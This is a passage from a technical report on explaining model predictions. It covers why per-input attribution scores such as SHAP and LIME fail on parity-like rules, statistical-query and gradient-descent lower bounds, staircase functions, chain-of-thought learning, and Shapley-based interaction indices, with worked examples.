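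Some trained models fall into a class favourable to per-input scores, such as the mushroom classifier that Ferrere and colleagues reproduced almost exactly with one-input effects. For these models, the impossibility theorems matter little in practice, as long as the scores come from a suitable fit. Training doesn't guarantee that a model falls into this class, since Kang and colleagues found that linear fits were poor for language models on long texts.

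Restricting the rules to a narrow class is also not enough by itself. Parity and majority on three inputs are both decision trees of depth three, and both belong to the class for which SHAP is informative. Suppose a reader sees the three scores of 1/3 and wants to know whether flipping the first input would change the answer. It would not under majority (the null hypothesis) and would under parity (the alternative), but the scores are the same for both rules. No test based on these scores can therefore have a specificity and sensitivity that add up to more than 1. This matches Bilodeau and colleagues' conclusion, here for a class of only 128 simple rules.

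Smoothness does not resolve this ambiguity either. The product $x_1x_2x_3$ and the average of the same three inputs have the same SHAP values when all inputs equal 1, and both are smooth, with gradients of length at most $\sqrt3$ when the inputs lie between −1 and 1. A limit on interactions would distinguish them by excluding the product. For one-input models such as A and B, a limit on interactions changes nothing, but a limit on curvature helps.

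### Correlated inputs

Correlation between inputs can also make scores unreliable, even in a model with no interactions. Suppose a model predicts the price of a flat as a weighted sum, $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, of its floor area $x_1$ and its number of rooms $x_2$, both rescaled to the same range. If the two inputs are almost identical in the data, the predictions depend almost entirely on $w_1+w_2$, so one training run may put most of the weight on floor area and another on the number of rooms.

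Scores that are correct for each model can still rank the two inputs in opposite orders, and the order reverses in up to half of the comparisons between training runs. A ranking cannot be faithful to each model and also stay the same when the models differ. Averaging SHAP values over many separately trained models makes the result more stable and gives the two inputs tied scores, but the average no longer describes the particular model in use.

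Averaging SHAP scores over training runs does not make them more informative about parity. All networks that have learned parity perfectly give the same output as each other on every on/off input, so SHAP with a uniform reference returns the same scores for each network. When there are three inputs and all are on, majority also produces those scores.

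## What averaged measurements can find, in explanation and in training

Many explanation methods average a model's output over altered versions of the input, and gradient descent averages gradients over training examples. Learning theory has a standard method for working out what such averages can reveal, and parity is the usual hard case.

### Statistical queries

Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query model in the 1990s to study learning from noisy data. In this model, as Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines it, a learner never receives individual examples. It submits a function $q(x,y)$ with values between −1 and 1, where $x$ is a random input and $y$ is its correct output, and gets back a number $r$ with

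$$\big|\,r-\mathbb{E}\,[q(x,y)]\,\big|\le\tau .$$

The tolerance is $\tau$, and any answer within $\tau$ of the true value is allowed, including the least helpful one. Averaging over roughly $1/\tau^2$ random examples is enough to answer one query, or about 10,000 examples for a tolerance of 0.01.

Suppose the output is the parity $\chi_S$ of an unknown set $S$ of $k$ inputs among $n$, and the inputs are uniformly random. With $n=100$ and $k=5$ there are 75,287,520 candidate sets. Consider first a query of the form $y\,g(x)$, which asks how well the output correlates with some function $g$ of the inputs. Its true answer is

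$$\mathbb{E}\,[\chi_S(x)\,g(x)]=\hat g(S),$$

the Fourier coefficient of $g$ on the hidden set. Since $g$ lies between −1 and 1, Parseval's identity limits the sum of its squared coefficients to 1. At most $1/\tau^2$ sets can therefore have a coefficient of size $\tau$ or more. For every other candidate, zero is an allowed answer, so an answer of zero eliminates at most $1/\tau^2$ candidates. A learner that makes $T$ queries can be sure of finding the set only if $T/\tau^2$ is about as large as the number of candidates, which for a fixed $k$ grows like $n^k$.

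More general queries do not help. Because $y$ is either +1 or −1, any query splits into two parts:

$$q(x,y)=\frac{q(x,1)+q(x,-1)}{2}+y\,\frac{q(x,1)-q(x,-1)}{2}.$$

The first part does not involve $y$, so a learner that knows the input distribution can compute its average unaided. The second part is a correlation query. *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (2020) credits this reduction to Bshouty and Feldman.

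For five relevant inputs among 100, the trade-off between tolerance and number of queries is:

| Tolerance | Examples needed to answer one query | Sets that one query can test | Queries needed to cover every set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 100 | 100 | 752,876 |
| 0.01 | about 10,000 | 10,000 | 7,529 |
| 0.001 | about 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 76 |

The formal bound in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022) is half the number in the last column, or 3,765 queries at a tolerance of 0.01.

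These figures count averages, and a learner with access to the individual examples needs very few of them. With 40 random examples, the chance that any wrong set of five matches all the outputs is below one in 10,000. Checking 75 million sets against those examples would still be slow, but Zhao describes a faster method. If each input is written as 0 or 1, the parity is the remainder when the sum of the inputs in the set is divided by 2. Each example then gives a linear equation with 100 unknowns, one for whether each input belongs to the set. Slightly more than 100 random examples usually determine the solution, and Gaussian elimination finds it quickly, however many inputs the parity combines.

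Elimination is fragile because a few wrong outputs can corrupt the whole solution. But even with noise, examples can be more useful than averages. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* describes a class of parities confined to a small, known block of the inputs. An efficient algorithm can learn this class from noisy examples, but no efficient algorithm can learn it from statistical queries.

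### Which explanation methods are averages

When the perturbations are uniformly random, a linear surrogate's weight for input $i$ is the average of $x_if(x)$. This average is a statistical query with $g(x)=x_i$, whose only non-zero Fourier coefficient is on the set $\{i\}$. Fitting a surrogate to 100 inputs therefore tests only the 100 single-input sets. On a parity of five inputs, running more perturbations only brings the estimated weights closer to zero.

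Marginal effects have the same weakness. The marginal effect of an input is the model's average output with that input on minus its average output with it off. In Fourier terms, this is $2\hat f(\{i\})$, twice the surrogate weight.

How much a smoothed gradient hides an input's effect depends on the amount of smoothing. Suppose an analyst flips one input of a 20-input parity and averages the effect over versions in which each of the other inputs flips with probability $p$. The average effect is $(1-2p)^{19}$ times the effect at the original input values. At $p=0.1$ that factor is 0.014, and it takes around 5,000 comparisons to distinguish the effect from sampling noise. At $p=0.5$ the average effect is zero. Flipping the input once at the original values, without averaging, shows the full effect.

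The lower bound relies on uniformly random inputs, since different parities are uncorrelated only under that distribution. In a small neighbourhood of one example they are strongly correlated, so a surrogate fitted there can give a parity's inputs large weights. The bound does not apply to SHAP for a similar reason, as many of the masks it averages over keep nearly all of the inputs. For a five-input parity hidden among 100 inputs, SHAP with a uniform reference assigns a fifth of the output to each of the five and zero to the other 95, so it can find the relevant inputs.

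### Direct queries

Anyone who can mask inputs can run the model on inputs of their own choice. Learning theory calls these runs membership queries, and this report calls them direct queries. They make it easy to find a parity by running the model once on the original values and then once with each input flipped. The inputs whose flips reverse the output are the ones the parity depends on. With 100 inputs, this takes 101 runs, whether the parity has order two or order 100.

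If the analyst knows that at most five inputs matter, flipping inputs in groups takes fewer runs. Flipping a group reverses a parity exactly when the group contains an odd number of relevant inputs. Finding the relevant inputs is then the same problem as locating errors in a message sent with an error-correcting code, where the receiver computes the parities of certain groups of bits and works out from them which bits arrived wrong. One BCH code for 127-bit messages locates up to five errors from 35 such groups. Ignoring 27 of the positions leaves 100, so 35 runs with groups flipped, plus one on the original input, are enough to find five relevant inputs among 100. No method can guarantee success with fewer than 27 yes/no answers, because 26 answers have only 67,108,864 possible combinations, fewer than the number of ways to choose five inputs from 100. Kang and colleagues' SPEX algorithm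 also uses error-correcting codes to search for interactions in language models.

These procedures assume that the model computes only a parity. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin published a more general method in 1989 for a problem in cryptography, and Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour later adapted it to learning. It finds every set of inputs whose Fourier coefficient has absolute value at least $\theta$, a chosen threshold, without testing the sets one at a time.

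The method decides for one input after another whether it belongs to the set. After $j$ inputs, each branch of the search corresponds to a set $A$ of those inputs, and contains all the sets that agree with $A$ so far. The branch's total squared weight is

$$\sum_{B\subseteq\{j+1,\dots,n\}}\hat f(A\cup B)^2=\mathbb{E}\big[f(u,w)\,f(u',w)\,\chi_A(u)\,\chi_A(u')\big],$$

where $u$ and $u'$ are two independent random settings of the first $j$ inputs, and $w$ is one random setting of the rest. If the total is below $\theta^2$, no set in the branch can reach the threshold and the algorithm drops it. For outputs between −1 and 1, Parseval's identity allows at most $1/\theta^2$ branches to reach $\theta^2$ at each stage. With a pure parity only one does, so 100 inputs require about 200 estimates.

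The right-hand side is also an average, but each term is the product of the outputs of two runs that share the setting $w$. Random examples hardly ever contain such pairs when many inputs remain undecided, so the analyst has to create them. A linear surrogate therefore fails on parity because of the particular average it computes. If the perturbations flip inputs at random, the few thousand runs an analyst typically collects for the fit would usually be enough to identify a pure parity by elimination.

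### Limits on what masked runs can convey

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, derive a limit that applies however the analyst processes the results. They treat explanation as communication over a noisy channel. The message is the set of $k$ inputs that matter among $d$, and each masked run of the model is one use of the channel. Naming the set takes $\log_2\binom dk$ bits, or approximately $k\log_2(d/k)$ when $k$ is much smaller than $d$. If one run conveys at most $C$ bits, reliable recovery requires

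$$T>\frac kC\log_2\frac dk$$

runs. When an explanation demands more bits per run than $C$, they prove that the probability of error approaches one as the problem and the number of runs grow together. No choice of masks and no decoding method avoids this. If the explanation must instead give all $d$ scores to a fixed precision, the required number of runs grows in proportion to $d$.

The value of $C$ depends on the noise. In their main example, the output is a weighted sum of the kept inputs plus Gaussian noise, and a run conveys at most

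$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{\text{signal variance}}{\text{noise variance}}\Big)$$

bits. When noise is already low, halving its standard deviation adds about one bit per run. Without noise or rounding, this formula sets no limit at all.

Karakaya and Ercetin tested the prediction on a simulated model with 12 inputs, two of which mattered. There are 66 possible pairs, so the message identifying the right one is about six bits. A decoder that tried every pair began to succeed at close to the predicted number of runs. Lasso regression, which resembles LIME, needed more runs, and ordinary least squares, which resembles the regression version of SHAP, needed the most. In another simulation, the model summed the brightness of the face region in a photograph. With 800 runs, the explanation located the face when the image was divided into about 60 patches, but not when it was divided into about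 10,000 pixels.

A parity can still be found despite this limit. A yes/no output conveys at most one bit, so identifying five inputs among 100 takes at least 27 runs, and the BCH code comes close with 36. The numbers for statistical queries are much larger because of the averaging.

Karakaya and Ercetin also added products of pairs of inputs to the simulated model and removed the noise. Both regression methods then kept making errors, even when the single-input effects were fairly large compared with the products. Karakaya and Ercetin interpret these errors as a loss of channel capacity, but their argument supports a weaker conclusion. They treat interactions as Gaussian noise, which by their own account gives a lower bound on capacity, but proving that recovery is impossible requires an upper bound. Interactions in a deterministic model are also not random, since the same mask always produces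 the same output, and a decoder with terms for pairs could use them. The persistent errors are a failing of linear decoders, consistent with the poor linear fits that Kang and colleagues measured on language models.

### Gradient descent also averages

Training can run into the same difficulty, because a gradient is an average over examples. Let $h_\theta$ be a model with parameters $\theta$. For squared error, the gradient of the average loss is

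$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(y-h_\theta(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta h_\theta(x)\big].$$

Once the product is multiplied out, the correct outputs $y$ appear only in the average of $y\,\nabla_\theta h_\theta(x)$, which is one correlation query for each parameter. If no parameter's derivative correlates noticeably with the hidden parity, the gradient is nearly the same whichever set of inputs defines that parity. Zhao uses this to prove a lower bound for gradient descent with random noise added to each step. To learn an arbitrary parity of $d$ uniformly random inputs, noisy gradient descent needs either a number of steps that grows exponentially with $d$ or noise that shrinks exponentially with $d$. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) makes the same connection for gradients with limited accuracy.

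*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) extends the result from the average over all inputs to the average over a finite training set. If the number of relevant inputs is proportional to $d$, a model trained with a polynomial number of gradient evaluations does hardly better than one that always predicts zero. The theorem assumes that the small errors in the gradients take an unhelpful form, but ordinary rounding errors may not take that form.

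These bounds do not cover every kind of training. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, computes each step from a small batch of examples, and individual examples contain enough information to solve for a parity. With a specially designed network and sufficiently accurate arithmetic, gradient steps can carry out Gaussian elimination. Standard networks are not designed this way, so their behavior has to be tested by experiment.

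In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained several kinds of network, including small transformers (the architecture behind language models), to compute parities of $k$ inputs out of $n$, with $k$ from 2 to 4 and $n$ equal to 10, 20 or 30. Each kind of network had at least one learning rate at which it succeeded within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials. The number of steps grew roughly as $n$ raised to a power proportional to $k$, as the statistical query bound would suggest. Accuracy stayed at chance for most of training and then rose abruptly to 100%.

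Across a large number of trials, no run succeeded early by luck, and widening the network did not speed up learning as parallel search would, so the networks were not searching at random. Barak and colleagues traced the progress to high-order terms in the network's units. A unit that compares the sum of its inputs with a threshold behaves like a majority vote, which contains small contributions from parities of every odd order. For a parity of four inputs, the first gradient on a relevant input's weight equals an order-three coefficient of the unit's threshold function, while the gradient on an irrelevant input's weight equals an order-five coefficient. With 31 inputs and equal starting weights, these gradients are about 0.0025 and 0.0003 in magnitude. The difference exceeds the sampling noise for a single weight only after on the order of 100,000 examples, and the number needed rises steeply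 with the order of the parity.

### Staircases

A high-order parity is much easier to learn if the target function also contains lower-order terms that lead up to it. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of four inputs hidden among $d$:

$$z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3+z_1z_2z_3z_4\qquad\text{and}\qquad z_1z_2z_3z_4 .$$

The first function is called a staircase. Its term $z_1$ correlates with a single input, so gradient descent finds that input quickly. Once the network depends on $z_1$, the term $z_1z_2$ makes $z_2$ easy to find, and so on up to the fourth input. The second function has no term that correlates with a single input, so training has to find all four inputs at once.

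The leap of a function measures this difference. It is the largest number of new inputs that any Fourier term introduces, when the terms are ordered to make this number as small as possible. The leap is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the lone product. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) gives two intermediate cases: $x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ has leap 2, and $x_1x_2x_3+x_4$ has leap 3, because putting $x_4$ first does not reduce the number of new inputs in the product.

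Abbe and his co-authors conjecture that a function with leap $L$ takes about $d^{\,L-1}$ training steps, or about $d$ steps if $L=1$. For $d=100$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is 100 steps for the staircase and a million for the lone product. They prove a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs and a modified training procedure, and lower bounds for correlation queries grow similarly with the leap. In a simulation with 100 inputs, they trained a network on a sum of four products with 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs. The error fell in separate stages as the network learned one product after another. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) gives a more complete result for leap 1, proving that for large two-layer networks it is necessary and nearly sufficient for learning from a number of examples proportional to $d$. The exceptions include some functions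 with symmetries that stall the training.

Per-input scores can describe a function poorly even when the function is easy to learn. The four terms of the staircase each contribute a quarter of its variance, so the best linear surrogate has an R squared of 0.25. The surrogate gives $z_1$ a weight of 1 and the other three inputs a weight of 0, although flipping $z_4$ always changes the output by 2. When all four inputs are +1, the SHAP values with a uniform reference are 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25. These values correctly show that all four inputs matter, but flipping $z_1$ takes the output from 4 to −4, a change of 8, which is nearly four times its score.

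### The globality barrier

The leap assumes that inputs are independent, which words in a text are not. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure for arbitrary sequences of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. The globality of a task is the smallest number of tokens that, together with the number of times each token occurs in the input, carries a noticeable amount of information about the answer. An amount is noticeable if it shrinks no faster than an inverse power of the input's length. A parity of $k$ inputs among $n$, with $k$ at most $n/2$, has globality $k$, since any $k-1$ of the inputs are independent of the answer.

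They conjecture that a standard transformer can efficiently learn to beat random guessing if and only if the globality stays constant as inputs get longer. In their main test, the model must decide whether two points lie on the same cycle of a graph, which consists of either one cycle of $2n$ points or two cycles of $n$ points. Any $n-1$ of the graph's connections look the same in both cases. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 steps once $n$ reached 7, and the difficulty also rose steeply with $n$ for models with 25 and 85 million parameters. They prove the negative half of the conjecture for one variant of this task, under assumptions about how training runs.

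Some rules that depend on many inputs are not hard under this definition, because it includes the token counts. If each input is a token for "on" or "off", the counts alone determine the parity of all $n$ inputs and whether exactly half of them are on. This kind of difficulty comes from having to discover which inputs matter. When every input matters, there is only one candidate set, so the statistical query bound is trivial.

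Transformers may still struggle with full-length parity for other reasons. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) proves an upper bound on a transformer's errors on new inputs, assuming that training finds a solution with small parameters whose loss changes little under small perturbations. The bound gets worse as the number and order of the function's Fourier terms increase. For the parity of all the inputs, it grows exponentially with the number of inputs when the model has to answer immediately. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect training to succeed, though it doesn't prove that training will fail.

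### Intermediate steps

Writing out intermediate results can turn one rule with many inputs into a series of rules with two. For a parity of $k$ inputs, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues use the running products

$$y_1=x_1,\qquad y_2=y_1x_2,\qquad\dots,\qquad y_k=y_{k-1}x_k .$$

Each new value depends on at most two earlier tokens, so the globality falls from $k$ to 2. The training data has to contain these steps, because giving the model space for working without examples of what to write there does not help. The same impossibility proof still applies to the graph task in that case, and they conjecture that this is true in general. They also trained a model to compute each step from only the question and the preceding step. After training on parities of up to 30 bits, it handled parities of 50 to 55 bits.

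Kim and Suzuki arrange the steps as a tree. For eight relevant inputs, the first level multiplies four pairs, the second combines the four results into two, and the third produces the answer. A simple transformer can do each multiplication in two operations. Its attention layer averages the two chosen values, which gives 1 or −1 if they agree and 0 if they differ. Its feedforward layer then maps 1 and −1 to 1, and 0 to −1. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) similarly proves that for any parity of up to half the inputs, there is a transformer that can compute it one written step at a time.

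Training gets easier because there are fewer candidates. There are 186,087,894,300 ways to choose eight relevant inputs from 100. With the tree, the model has to find seven pairs, choosing from at most 5,565 pairs at each step. Each intermediate product is a training target that correlates perfectly with the right pair and not at all with most others, so the averaged gradient is informative. Kim and Suzuki prove that their transformer learns any such parity in one gradient step if training supplies the correct earlier values. If the model has to generate those values itself, a number of steps logarithmic in $d$ is enough, provided that extra data lets it check its intermediate results. In Lintilhac and Shaikh's analysis, writing out the steps reduces the growth of the error bound from exponential to linear.

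Written steps also affect what an attribution measures. Suppose a model has written out the running products and computes its final answer from $y_{k-1}$ and $x_k$. If an analyst masks $x_1$ but leaves the written steps in place, the answer stays the same and $x_1$ receives a score of zero. But if the analyst changes $x_1$ and lets the model write its steps again, the answer reverses.

A transformer can also learn to do the steps internally. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) start training with all the steps written out, then replace them with blanks one level of the tree at a time. The network learns to compute each missing level in one of its own layers. For eight relevant inputs this takes three stages and three layers, after which the model answers in a single pass without writing out any steps. They prove that a polynomial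 number of examples is enough, even when the order of the parity grows in proportion to the length of the input. The proof is for a simplified transformer whose attention depends only on position and whose feedforward function is fixed in advance, and their experiments on multi-layer transformers agree with it.

### Parities in trained models

When training provides only final answers, the inputs are close to independent and balanced, and the relevant inputs are numerous and unknown, it is reasonable to infer from the lower bounds that trained models seldom contain pure high-order parities. Real training often departs from these conditions, so the lower bounds do not establish that the failure of per-input scores on such rules has little practical importance.

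Parities of low order are easy to learn. One hundred inputs form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, few enough for the kind of training that Barak and colleagues studied. The bank's rule for holding payments is a parity of order two, and XGBoost learned XOR perfectly in Fryer and colleagues' experiment.

Averaged measurements can detect a higher-order parity when the data are unbalanced. If each input is +1 three quarters of the time, the covariance between a five-input parity and each of its members is about 0.05, compared with 0 for irrelevant inputs. A few thousand examples are enough to detect that difference, and gradient descent can then find the relevant inputs one by one. Model design can also help. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues point out that a transformer could probably learn a parity it otherwise couldn't if its encoding of positions happened to mark the relevant inputs.

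Huang and colleagues' result is the most important exception for language models, whose training texts contain many worked calculations and arguments. It proves that a network can learn a high-order parity from worked steps and later compute it without writing them out. The proof does not cover ordinary training on text, because the procedure removes the steps on a schedule that matches the structure of the problem.

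A model without any pure parity may still depend heavily on interactions. The staircase has leap 1, which makes it about as easy to learn as a function of four hidden inputs can be, yet three quarters of its variance comes from products of two or more inputs. Only measurements on a language model can determine how much of its behaviour has this form.

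## Scores for pairs and larger groups of inputs

Interaction indices add scores for pairs and larger groups of inputs to the single-input scores. Most of these indices come from cooperative game theory, as does the Shapley value.

### What a group adds beyond its parts

The Möbius coefficient of a group $S$ is what the value function $v(S)$ contains beyond the coefficients of all the smaller groups inside $S$:

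$$a(S)=v(S)-\sum_{T\subsetneq S}a(T)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T).$$

The coefficient for the empty group is the output with everything masked. For one input, it is the change in output when that input is added to the empty set, and for a pair, it is the second difference $\delta_{ij}(\varnothing)$. Game theorists call the coefficient the Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi. The dividends of all the groups inside $T$ add up to $v(T)$, so together the dividends contain all the information in $v$.

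For the bank's rule, which holds a payment when exactly one of "abroad" and "notice filed" is true, the dividends are:

| Payment | Reference | Location | Notice | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abroad, notice filed (passes) | At home, no notice | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Abroad, no notice (held) | At home, no notice | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Abroad, no notice (held) | Average over all four combinations | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

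In the first row, either departure from the reference would trigger a hold by itself, but the two together do not. The second row uses the same rule but shows no interaction, because the customer and the reference have the same value for the notice and masking it changes nothing. A zero for a pair is therefore weak evidence that a model treats the two inputs separately.

Under any reference, the Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of its group, just as it divides Fourier terms under a uniform reference:

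$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{a(S)}{|S|}.$$

This explains the zero scores of the payment that passes, since $1-2/2=0$. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) conclude more generally in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that an input can have a score of zero while taking part in several interactions of opposite sign.

### Sharing out the dividends

An interaction index of order $k$ scores every group of up to $k$ inputs. Dividends from larger interactions get no separate score, and the indices differ mainly in how they assign these dividends to the scored groups. All the indices below are linear in $v$, treat interchangeable inputs alike and give zero to any group containing an input that has no effect. For single-input scores, only the Shapley value satisfies these conditions and completeness. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *Faith-Shap* that the same conditions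 do not determine a unique index once pairs are scored, so each definition needs a further condition.

Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens defined the Shapley interaction index in 1999. It fuses the members of $S$ into one player and adds the players in random order. The dividend of a larger group $R$ counts towards $S$ only if the rest of $R$ arrives before the fused player, which gives

$$I_S=\sum_{R\supseteq S}\frac{a(R)}{|R|-|S|+1}.$$

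The extra condition is a recursive axiom. For a pair, it requires the score to equal one input's Shapley value when the other input is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. The index is not complete, because its single-input scores are the Shapley values, which already add up to the whole output difference. Including the scores for pairs generally changes that total.

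Dhamdhere and colleagues restore completeness in the Shapley–Taylor index. Groups smaller than $k$ keep exactly their own dividends, and groups of size $k$ also absorb everything above:

$$I^{k}_S=a(S)\ \text{ if } |S|<k,\qquad I^{k}_S=\sum_{R\supseteq S}\binom{|R|}{k}^{-1}a(R)\ \text{ if } |S|=k.$$

The interaction distribution axiom forbids giving any part of a pure interaction to a group that is smaller than the interaction and below the top order. The formula can also be read as adding inputs in a random order and giving the whole dividend of $R$ to the last $k$ of its members to arrive.

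Bordt and von Luxburg's $n$-Shapley values keep the Shapley interaction index at the top order and correct the lower orders until the scores are complete. The $n$ in the name is the highest order scored, written $k$ here:

$$\Phi^{k}_S=I_S\ \text{ if } |S|=k,\qquad \Phi^{k}_S=\Phi^{k-1}_S+B_{k-|S|}\sum_{\substack{K\subseteq N\setminus S\\ |K|=k-|S|}} I_{S\cup K}\ \text{ if } |S|<k.$$

The $B$'s are the Bernoulli numbers, beginning with $B_1=-1/2$ and $B_2=1/6$. At order two, an input's own score is its Shapley value minus half the sum of its pair scores. Unlike the other complete indices, this one has top-order scores that satisfy the recursive axiom.

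Faith-Shap starts from the regression that returns Shapley values. Tsai and colleagues keep its weighting of the masks but let the fitted function include groups of up to $k$ inputs. They prove that only one index is both a best fit of this kind and complete, given the shared conditions:

$$F_S=a(S)+(-1)^{k-|S|}\frac{|S|}{k+|S|}\binom{k}{|S|}\sum_{\substack{R\supset S\\|R|>k}}\frac{\binom{|R|-1}{k}}{\binom{|R|+k-1}{k+|S|}}\,a(R).$$

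AND on four inputs, all on and with "off" as the reference, has a single dividend of 1, which belongs to the group of four. At order two, the indices share it out as follows:

| Index | Each input | Each pair | Total of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3 |
| $n$-Shapley values | −1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/5 | 3/10 | 1 |

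With three of the four inputs kept, the true output is 0. The Shapley–Taylor scores for those three inputs and their pairs add up to 0.5, the Faith-Shap scores to 0.3 and the $n$-Shapley values to 0.25. Faith-Shap has the smallest weighted error over all masks, but it gives negative scores to inputs that never lower the output.

For each of the three complete indices at order two, an input's own score plus half the score of every pair it belongs to equals its Shapley value. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) proves this result. The indices therefore divide the same Shapley value differently between the input's own score and its pair scores.

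Interaction indices can disagree about the sign of an interaction. Tsai and colleagues imagine 11 people working on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes one unit, and friction within each pair reduces the team's output by 0.1 units. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 used to build the example. Shapley–Taylor gives each person 0, because nobody achieves anything alone, and divides the total of 5.5 among the 55 pairs. Each pair therefore gets +0.1, as though people worked better together. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair exactly 0.

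Dhamdhere and colleagues give examples that support the opposite conclusion. For $x_1+x_2+x_3+c\,x_1x_2x_3$, Shapley–Taylor gives each input its coefficient of 1 and each pair $c/3$, while the Shapley interaction index gives each pair $c/2$, which inflates the total interaction by half. Correcting the single-input scores to restore completeness can make them negative, which Dhamdhere and colleagues object to. They put the corrected score at $1-c/3$, but their own definition gives $1-c/6$, which is still negative for any $c$ above 6.

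### Integrated Hessians and Archipelago

Neural networks have slopes, which allows a different construction. Integrated Gradients returns a score for input $i$ that is itself a smooth function of the example, so Janizek and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients to that score. The result, Integrated Hessians, measures how much input $j$ contributes to the score of input $i$. For two different inputs it is

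$$\Gamma_{ij}=(x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\big(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha\,d\beta .$$

The entry $\Gamma_{ii}$ is input $i$'s Integrated Gradients score minus its interactions, and all the entries add up to the output difference.

Many networks use the ReLU function, which is made of straight pieces, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Janizek and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation before computing the scores, without retraining the network. They compared two sentiment models on the sentence "this movie was not bad". A pre-trained transformer classified it as positive and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A smaller network trained from scratch classified it as negative, and its main interactions were negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

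*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) introduces Archipelago, which finds interactions and scores them in separate steps and needs only outputs on masked inputs. To find interactions, it computes the second difference of each pair twice, once with all the other inputs masked and once with all of them kept, and averages the squares of the two results. It then merges overlapping pairs into disjoint groups and gives each group $G$ the score $v(G)-v(\varnothing)$.

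On two-input XOR with both inputs on and a zero baseline, where Integrated Gradients returns two zeros, the methods give:

| Method | Each input | The pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor, Faith-Shap, $n$-Shapley values (order two) | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1/2 | −1 | 0 |
| Archipelago | none, inputs merged | 0 (detection strength 4) | 0 |

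The second derivative of $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$ is −2 and the integral of $\alpha\beta$ is 1/4, so Integrated Hessians assigns −1/2 to each of the pair's two entries. The other half of the interaction is included in the single-input entries, which are 1/2 instead of 1. Archipelago detects the interaction but then scores the pair 0, because turning both inputs on gives the same output as turning both off.

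Tsang and colleagues defend this separation with the example of a review that contains both "bad" and "awful". Both words lower the sentiment, but "awful" lowers it less when "bad" is already there than it would alone, so the second difference is positive. A reader who sees a positive score for this pair may mistake it for praise. On a sentiment model, Archipelago's most extreme scores correlated at 0.84 with human ratings of phrases, against 0.29 for Shapley–Taylor and −0.02 for the Shapley interaction index. The test favors Archipelago, because annotators rated the sentiment of whole phrases, not how far the words' joint effect departs from the sum of their separate effects.

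Archipelago tests each pair of inputs against two backgrounds, one with all the other inputs masked and one with all of them kept, so the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of inputs. It assumes that kept and masked inputs seldom interact in mixtures, which can fail, for example in a majority vote among five. With everyone on and "off" as the reference, the second difference of any two votes is zero whether the other three are all off or all on. Archipelago would therefore find no interaction and give every voter a score of 0, although the output has risen from 0 to 1.

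### What a cap on order hides

Parity and the average of three inputs have the same SHAP values at (1, 1, 1). Scores for pairs distinguish them, but the same ambiguity returns one order higher. Compare

$$x_1x_2x_3\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3}{3}$$

at (1, 1, 1), with masked inputs averaged over +1 and −1. The product has one dividend of 1, for the group of three, which order-two Shapley–Taylor divides equally among the three pairs. The other function has a dividend of 1/3 for each pair and nothing higher. Both explanations consist of 0 for every input and 1/3 for every pair, but the outputs separate after one flip:

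| Inputs flipped | $x_1x_2x_3$ | Average of the pair products |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | −1 | −1/3 |
| Two | 1 | −1/3 |
| Three | −1 | 1 |

Using another index of the same order changes which functions receive identical scores, but some different functions still do. Faith-Shap and $n$-Shapley values distinguish the product $x_1x_2x_3$ from the average of the pair products, because they assign the product −1/6 for each input and 1/2 for each pair. But both assign the same scores to $-(x_1+x_2+x_3)/6+(x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3)/2$, which has no three-way interaction.

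Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if a model is a sum of functions of at most $k$ inputs each, its order-$k$ Shapley values recover that sum, with each group's score equal to the value of that group's function at the example. The order-$k$ Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap scores are then the same as these values. The result holds even for correlated inputs if the analyst draws masked inputs independently of the kept ones. If the analyst instead averages over masked inputs conditional on the kept ones, the inputs must be independent.

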